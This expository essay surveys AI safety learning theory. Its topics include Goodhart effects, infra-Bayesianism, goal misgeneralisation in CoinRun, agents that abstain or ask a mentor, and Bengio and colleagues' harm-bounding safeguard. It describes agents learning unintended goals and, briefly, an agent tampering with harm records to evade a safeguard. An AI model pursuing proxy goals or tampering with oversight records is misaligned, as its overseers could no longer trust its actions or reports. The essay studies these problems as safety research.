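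Part of the bias returns if the prior is wrong. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the learner still assumes 1, the best-looking option has an average shrunken estimate of 0.86 and an average true value of 0.34. The learner overestimates it by 0.52 on average, compared with 1.38 without shrinkage.

Misjudging how reliable the estimates are can do more damage. *AISC team report* (2023), from an AI safety research programme, gives examples in which the size of the error varies from option to option. In these cases, a moderately high estimate suggests a good option, but an extremely high one is mostly a sign of a large error. For instance, suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine options in ten and 10 for the rest, with no way to tell which options are which. An option with an estimate of 2 is then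 worth 1.5 on average, while an option with an estimate of 6 is worth only 0.06. A learner who believed that every error had a standard deviation of 0.5 would value the second option at 4.8 and choose it.

### Demski, Armstrong and untested hypotheses

Two AI safety researchers, Abram Demski and Stuart Armstrong, discussed whether a Bayesian can rely on shrinkage, in the context of machines that pursue goals their designers can't specify exactly. The economist Charles Goodhart had observed that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves this problem when it comes from ordinary estimation error, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

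The first argument is that if optimizing hard for one imperfect hypothesis is unsafe, optimizing hard for a weighted average of several should be unsafe too. The average may be closer to the truth and so tolerate more optimization, but it is still an approximation. Averaging gives only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose an architect believes that residents care about only one thing, which is quiet with probability 40%, light with 30% and greenery with 30%. A compromise design that half satisfies each wish has an expected score of 0.5. A design with perfect light and greenery but as much noise as possible has an expected score of 0.6, so the architect chooses it, even though quiet is the most likely thing to matter.

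Demski also points out that the Bayesian guarantee rests on realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Shrinkage removes predictable disappointment only as judged by the learner's own prior. If the true hypothesis is missing, the learner can keep overestimating even after many observations. Training for calibration would correct a recurring error, but it can't correct errors on extreme values that the learner has hardly ever met, and strong optimisation leads to those values. An architect who compares two designs will probably find both fairly ordinary, while a program that searches a million may return one that scores well only because the scoring rule has never been tested on a building like it. The AISC report adds that a prior over possible mistakes in the prior doesn't solve the problem, since it can be mistaken too.

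Armstrong agreed in reply that realizability is necessary, but he thought designers could often supply what is missing. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he supposes that the designers know which variables might matter but not which ones do. Some may be good in proportion to their amount, some may be necessary for anything else to have value, and some may be disastrous if they fall too low. Averaging over all the possibilities then produces caution without a separate rule. If unbearable noise would make the building uninhabitable, the architect should score the noisy design as −10 on the hypothesis that residents care about quiet. Its average score is now 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 = −3.4, far below the compromise's score.

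Armstrong turns this into a general argument against worst-case rules. Anyone who recommends such a rule should have a reason to expect it to work better. But if they know the reason, they can include it in the Bayesian average and weigh it against other gains. A worst-case rule doesn't allow this weighing, so if one variable is already the lowest, an agent that maximises the minimum will give up almost any amount of the others for a tiny chance of improving it.

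A comment on the essay gives a case where the worst-case rule is appropriate. A driver must take one of two roads, and an enemy has a single mine to place. A driver who thinks the roads are equally dangerous might as well take the left one every time, but an enemy who knows this will always mine the left. If the driver tosses a coin, the risk is 50% wherever the mine is. The driver finds this strategy by considering the worst placement, which makes sense here because the enemy is looking for that placement too.

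Armstrong seems right about dangers that someone can describe. The driver's hypotheses can include the enemy's motives, and the architect's scores can account for a known cliff. But his argument assumes that the designers have a list of the relevant variables, and he concedes that the problem remains if they have missed one or misclassified it. Demski's objection concerns those cases. It defeats the claim that Bayesian averaging is safe under unlimited optimisation, though it doesn't show that any other rule is safe.

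### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning for agents that can't include the true hypothesis among those they consider. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces it with a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. If a learner uses the rule of succession to predict the flips, its estimate never converges. After seven flips, five of them heads, it gives heads a probability of 67%, and the next eight flips are all tails. It then gives heads only 35%, and the next 16 are all heads. The learner fails because it assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, and no fixed bias describes this sequence.

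An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by its worst expected value over the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered flip lands heads" contains all the distributions in which that is true, whatever happens on the odd-numbered flips. An agent with this hypothesis could bet confidently on the even flips while assuming nothing about the others. To stay consistent over time, the agent evaluates whole plans, and when it updates, it keeps track of the value a plan would have had if the observations had been different.

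In the article's main example, a powerful predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". A player may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice doesn't depend on his answers, thinks the bet favourable. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega can pick one that he will get wrong. His expected result is

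1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers a set of hypotheses that covers every way Omega might choose. Whatever answers she gives, she would lose money under at least one of these hypotheses, so she declines the bet.

The example illustrates the theory well but is a weaker argument against Bayesians. Bob loses because he left out the hypothesis that Omega picks questions to beat him, and a Bayesian who included it would decline too. If Omega can't predict coin tosses, either player could answer at random and gain five cents a round on average. The theory's advantage is that Ingrid doesn't need an accurate model of Omega, which nobody less clever than Omega could write down. But if her set allows an untried option to be arbitrarily bad, she will never try it. Guarantees about how much such a learner can lose require further assumptions, which belong in the discussion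 of agents that can ask for help.

### What a test is worth

I. J. Good, who helped to develop the estimate for unseen butterflies, proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser should never refuse free evidence. In symbols,

E[max over options of expected utility after the result] ≥ max over options of expected utility now

The proof is that she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. The inequality is strict if at least one possible result would make a different option better than her original choice. The theorem assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or effort, that gathering it doesn't change the payoffs, and that she has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

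Suppose a bettor facing Ellsberg's urn thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, and somebody offers to count them before she chooses between red and black. She will bet on black if there are more than 30 and on red otherwise. The count raises her chance of winning $100 from 33.3% to 41.8%, so she should pay up to about $8.50 for it. Under the worst-case rule with the full set of mixtures, the count is worth nothing to her, because in the worst case there are no black balls and she bets on red with or without the count.

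The same calculation for options A and B gives an enormous figure. With odds of 1 to 100 on the lethal hypothesis, a perfect test would let the agent take A if B is lethal and B if it is not, for an expected utility of

(1 + 100 × 10,000,002)/101 = 9,900,992

Without the test, the best option is B at 1.98. The agent should therefore be willing to give up almost 9.9 million units of utility for the test, even though the disputed choice was between 1 and 1.98. If the probability is exactly 1%, the test is worth about 9,900,001, so the small difference in probability that reversed the choice between A and B barely changes the value of testing.

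A test need not be perfect. Let s be the chance that it raises an alarm if B is lethal, and f the chance of a false alarm if B is safe. If the agent takes B only when there is no alarm, the test is worth about

(s − f) × 9.9 million

With s = 90% and f = 10%, this is about 7.9 million. After a clear result, the odds on the lethal hypothesis fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 900, and B has a mean of about 8.9 million. A test with s equal to f has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is worth nothing. Weighing or photographing B may be no more informative than seeing another emerald before t. A trial that would itself set off the disaster is useless because it carries the same risk as taking B immediately.

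The cautious rule also favours this test. With a set of probabilities from 0.5% to 1.5%, testing B and taking it only after a clear result has a lowest expected value of about 7.4 million, compared with 1 for taking A. The argument about means and worst cases therefore matters mostly when no informative test is available or the decision can't wait for one.

Both calculations depend on the agent considering the lethal hypothesis. An agent that had never thought of it would value B at 10,000,002 and the test at zero, because no result it considered possible could change its choice.

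## Agents that can abstain or ask for help

An agent can also overlook a hypothesis that fits all its training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn more reward. The networks earned reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

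When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent usually went past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills had carried over to the new levels but its goal had not. They call this goal misgeneralisation.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so the researchers let it pass through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. But the network's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those estimates. At least three goals fit the training levels equally well, and the two parts of the network learned different ones, neither of which was the coin.

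In a similar test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted.

### Keeping both goals open

A few training levels that separate the goals can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. These levels separate the goals as a reading at five kilograms separates the hypotheses about the spring. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which levels separate the goals, though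 the agent must be able to train on such levels and the reward there must be correct.

Stuart Armstrong, who defended Bayesian averaging against Demski, has a proposal for agents that get no rewards in the new situation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP interview, he describes a program trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Later it sees unlabeled pictures in which the word and the face disagree. The program can't learn from these pictures which feature matters, but it can learn that the two features don't always match. It should then form two hypotheses about its goal and keep both until it has a way to decide between them.

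*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this on the game. The program explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and formed two hypotheses, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

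| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Correct goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent hardly did better than random moves to the right, so it was probably picking up coins by accident. Keeping both goals helped, and a single yes-or-no answer from a person helped more. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the best agent, unlike the ordinary one, also practised on the new kind of level. The algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, which makes the result hard for others to check.

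Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can often achieve both goals in the same level. When goals compete, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores instead. Suppose one plan scores 9 on one goal and 1 on the other, and a second plan scores 4 on both. The first plan has the higher average, 5 against 4, but the more balanced second plan has the higher sum of logarithms, about 2.8 against 2.2.

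Mixing hypotheses doesn't help if they are directly opposed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of one hypothesis that he always wants a high bank balance, and another that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong agreed that combining opposed goals doesn't work, and said that an agent should ignore such grue-like reversals unless there is some hint of one. This is sensible, but it relies on the same preference for green over grue, which observing more emeralds can't justify.

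### Asking for help in CoinRun

An agent that can't decide between goals could ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave the CoinRun agent a mentor, another agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent seemed uncertain, the mentor chose the next action.

They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities that the network assigned to its possible actions. With each measure, the agent got the coin more often than without help. But it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. This is what one would expect of a network that had learned only to go right, since a coin in the middle of the level would not make it less certain which action to take.

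The researchers then used a separate program to detect unusual observations. It was barely better than the earlier measures when applied to the raw images, and it did better when applied to the network's internal features, but no better than asking for help at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions work because some of them come early. For example, an agent that asks on 5% of its steps has an 87% chance of asking at least once in the 40 steps before it passes a coin.

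To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the raw image. It asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the network's internal features, and it asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The network's features apparently contained no information about the coin, so no detector that relied on them could have detected that the coin had moved. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm. The training levels seem at least as important a cause, because Langosco's agents used the same algorithm and learned to pursue the coin once a few levels required it.

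### Why exploration usually assumes forgivable errors

Theories of learning by trial and error usually measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is the reward it missed by not acting optimally. The aim is to make total regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round goes to zero. If no error loses more than 1 unit of reward, a learner can try each of 1,000 options ten times and lose at most 10,000 units, or 0.01 per round over a million rounds. If one of the options loses a billion units, trying it once adds 1,000 per round to the average regret over the same million rounds.

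Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, list the assumptions that rule out such losses. Some theories assume that every loss is limited in size. Others assume that the learner returns to its starting point after each attempt, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Another approach counts regret only from the learner's current situation, so a learner that has made a disastrous, irreversible mistake can have no further regret if it makes the best choices still available.

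Without such an assumption, no learner can reliably get some choices right, even when there are only two options. Suppose one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, with nothing to indicate which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can only guess, unless it has prior knowledge, a safe alternative or someone to ask.

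### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can safely abstain but has no mentor. On each round it sees an input, a list of n numbers, and either commits or abstains. Committing means following a policy it learned earlier, with a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The most familiar input is the origin, where all n numbers are zero and the reward for committing is positive. Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent gets a noisy observation of this reward only when it commits.

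Suppose the reward at the origin is 0.5 and L = 1. The reward at distance d is then at least 0.5 − d, so committing can't lose anything within a distance of 0.5. The reward must be between 0.3 and 0.7 at a distance of 0.2. At a distance of 3, it could be anything from −2.5 to 1. With L = 2, the safe radius would shrink to 0.25.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent which explores without regard to distance can have infinite expected regret. For example, the first input might lie at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at 4 with probability 1/4, at 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If committing at distance d gives a reward of 1 − L × d, an agent that always commits on the first round to learn the outcome loses L × d − 1. Its average loss is also infinite, although each possible loss is finite. The proof depends on very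 distant inputs being fairly common. If the average distance is finite, so is the expected loss from the first attempt, but it may still be unacceptably large.

They also prove that caution has limits. Suppose L = 1, the agent will face 1,000 rounds, and every input lies at a distance of 1,000 from the origin. Committing gives a reward of 1 everywhere in a good world, but in a bad world the reward is 1 − d at distance d from the origin, which is 1 at the origin and −999 at a distance of 1,000. Until it commits, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in.

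- If it ever commits, it loses 999 in the bad world.
- If it never commits, it misses 1,000 in the good world.

If the two worlds are equally probable, the agent's average regret is at least 499.5 whatever it does. The same argument works for any T if the distance grows with T, so average regret per round can't go to zero. The two worlds are like green and grue, with a large loss for a wrong guess.

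The proof works only if the distance grows. At a distance of 10, a bad first attempt would lose only 9, and a thousand good rounds would easily make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error in their model stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. A death stays catastrophic however large T is, so the model represents errors that cause very large losses better than it represents irreversible ones.

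Between these extremes, they give an algorithm whose average regret does go to zero, provided that the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin and abstain on every input outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. In each cube, commit and keep an average of the rewards.
4. If that average is below zero by more than a margin for noise and for variation within the cube, abstain in that cube from then on.

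For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8. If the reward at the origin is 0.5 and L = 1, the agent explores far beyond the safe radius of 0.5. A single attempt near the edge of the ball could lose about 13, which is negligible when averaged over a million rounds. But inside the ball the agent commits until the data show harm, so the burden is on proving danger, as it was for Thiokol's engineers. That is acceptable if a loss of 13 means some spoiled goods, but not if it means a patient's death.

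The method is also very slow when inputs have many dimensions, because it learns about each cube separately, and in n dimensions halving the side of the cubes multiplies their number by 2^n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, which make the bound worse, the bound on average regret per round inside the ball is proportional to T^(−1/(n+2)) after T rounds. Reducing this factor to 0.1 takes a thousand rounds if the input is a single number, a trillion if it is ten numbers and 10^102 if it is a hundred. Even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers. Liaw and Plaut suggest using each attempt to learn about neighbouring cubes as well, but they don't expect this to remove the problem entirely.

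### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs, but it can use the mentor's answers for similar inputs. If it copies the action the mentor chose for another input, its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

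An agent that rarely asks for help can still be almost certain to meet a catastrophe. Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a separate coin toss has decided which of two actions is perfectly safe, so the mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With L = 1, its risk can reach 1/20,000 in the middle and average 1/40,000 across the section.

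An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent chooses the wrong action for about half of them. Its chance of survival is roughly

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000

or about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor always survives. In this example the agent could have saved itself by asking once in each section, on only 1% of the rounds. But if an agent's questions become a smaller and smaller share of the rounds, there is always a number of sections that outgrows the questions, and in the worst case its chance of survival goes to zero.

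The result is much better if the mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows and can learn. For example, the mentor may cross any slope below some fixed angle and refuse steeper ones. If the mentor crosses at 20 degrees and refuses at 30, only the angles in between are in doubt. The 10,000 independent coin tosses have no such pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume the standard conditions for learnability, which limit how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can produce. For some classes, they also assume that the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places.

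The agent gives a weight to each possible rule and lowers the weight of any rule that disagrees with the mentor's answers. Each round, it picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight and follows that rule unless it asks the mentor for help. It asks occasionally at random, and also when the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor gave the action the agent is about to take. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and asking about distant inputs limits how dangerous each wrong action can be.

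If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds with one-number inputs and L = 1 allow about 100 wrong actions, each with a risk of at most 1/10,000. Together these add about 1% to the risk of catastrophe. The agent asks for help on about 10% of rounds. Both percentages go to zero as T grows, but slowly in high dimensions. With ten-number inputs, the agent asks on about 72% of a million rounds by the same formula.

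The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to environments in which actions affect later situations, including some from which the agent can't recover. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same situation, so an early disaster counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterwards. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, had proved a related result in 2019. According to Plaut and colleagues, her version assumes finite numbers of situations and hypotheses, but her agent can eventually do better than its mentor. That mentor must never take an unsafe action and must sometimes take the best one.

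### Asking when hypotheses disagree

An agent can also decide when to ask by checking whether its remaining hypotheses agree. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh defined "knows what it knows" learners, which must either answer accurately or output "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. The simplest kind keeps every hypothesis that has fitted the data so far and answers only when they all agree. Each correct answer it sees after an "I don't know" refutes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with N hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. A learner that considers only green and grue answers for every emerald before t, outputs "I don't know" for the first one after t, and answers for every emerald after that.

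This protection can require many questions. A learner that may make mistakes can follow the majority of its hypotheses, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. With 1,000 hypotheses, it makes at most nine mistakes, whereas a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" 999 times. A language model with a confidence threshold falls in between, since it allows some wrong answers. The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the learner's list (realizability). If the list contains only "all emeralds are green", the learner answers at t without abstaining, even if that hypothesis is false.

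In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a less absolute version, the pessimistic agent. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward over that set, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, but less and less often. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. They also proved, under an assumption about the hypotheses the agent considers, that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause kinds of events that have never happened before. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the state the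 agent has reached, so the protection against disaster has to come from the pessimism.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar set of hypotheses in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to decide whether an agent may take an action. They assume that one hypothesis is right, but don't know which. Averaging the hypotheses' estimates of harm can understate the danger if the right one is in the minority. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but for any action there may be a hypothesis that predicts disaster. The problem is to decide which hypotheses are plausible enough to count.

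The solution depends on how low the posterior of the true hypothesis, w, can fall. Bengio and colleagues show that 1/w does not rise on average as data come in, so it behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that 1/w ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, somebody could profit on average by buying the share at the start and selling it at that point. So with a probability of at least 95%, w never falls below a twentieth of its prior value.

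The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is kept. If α is less than a twentieth of the true hypothesis's prior, there is at least a 95% chance that the true hypothesis always stays in the kept set. While it is in the set, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from the hypotheses in the set.

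Suppose there are three hypotheses about an action:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 80% |

The average probability of harm is 0.27%. With α = 5%, the set contains A and B, and the bound is 1%. But if the true hypothesis may have had a prior of only 1%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05%. The set then includes C and the bound is 80%, so an agent with any reasonable limit on risk would refuse the action.

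Bengio and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a game with ten slot machines. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features of a machine raised its average payout. If any payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable machines were also the most dangerous. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.00005. At values this close to zero, the safeguard refused almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it refused few actions and the agent often died. With values in between, the safeguard did about as well as one that used the plain posterior average.

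Even a correct estimate of harm doesn't protect an agent if the risk limit applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% risk of harm, has only a 7% chance of avoiding harm altogether.

For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that a milder bound is eventually enough. It uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is B in the table. This result requires that the data can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, so it doesn't cover cases like green and grue, but the stricter bound does. In their example, one hypothesis describes when harm has occurred and another describes when the records show harm. The two make the same predictions while the records are accurate, and a small enough α keeps both in the set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first hypothesis,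 the safeguard can then refuse an agent's first attempt to tamper.

### Distance, inaction and the mentor's knowledge

Distance is not always a good measure of unfamiliarity. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, yet it changes which action is right. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's theorem requires only that some description of situations exists under which nearby situations call for similar actions, and the agent doesn't have to know that description. But the agent still has to measure distances to decide when to ask for help. Somebody must therefore supply a distance measure that works or a detector for unfamiliar situations, and the X-ray detectors show how hard that is.

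Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also assumes that the rate L is known, but an estimate from the training domain may be much too low. The spring stretched ten centimetres per kilogram in the early readings, but if the metal yields, it stretches an average of about 23 centimetres per kilogram between two and five kilograms. An agent that estimated L from the early readings would expect its predictions to be safe over more than twice the actual safe distance.

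Doing nothing is safe for an agent that sorts parcels, but not for a car in the fast lane or a surgical robot during an operation. If the harm from inaction is known, a designer can subtract it from the reward for abstaining. For instance, a rule that forbids any operation with more than a 1% risk of death makes no sense for a patient who has a 10% chance of dying without one. If the harm is unknown and could be enormous, abstaining is just another untried action, and the agent faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem again. The slot machine test avoided this difficulty because the game ended when the safeguard had refused every action.

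The mentor in CoinRun had trained on the new levels, so it had already learned to go for the coin. A human mentor may have no such experience. The theorems about mentors compare the agent only with its mentor, and a mentor with a 99.9% chance of being safe on each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. An agent with no regret relative to that mentor could do equally badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that if no mentor for a task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

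A mentor can also be reliable in familiar situations but not know what to do in the one the agent asks about. An agent is most likely to ask when a situation is new, and the situation may be just as new to the mentor. In the models, the mentor always names an action, but a real mentor should sometimes say "I don't know". The agent then needs a safe way to wait while somebody runs a test.
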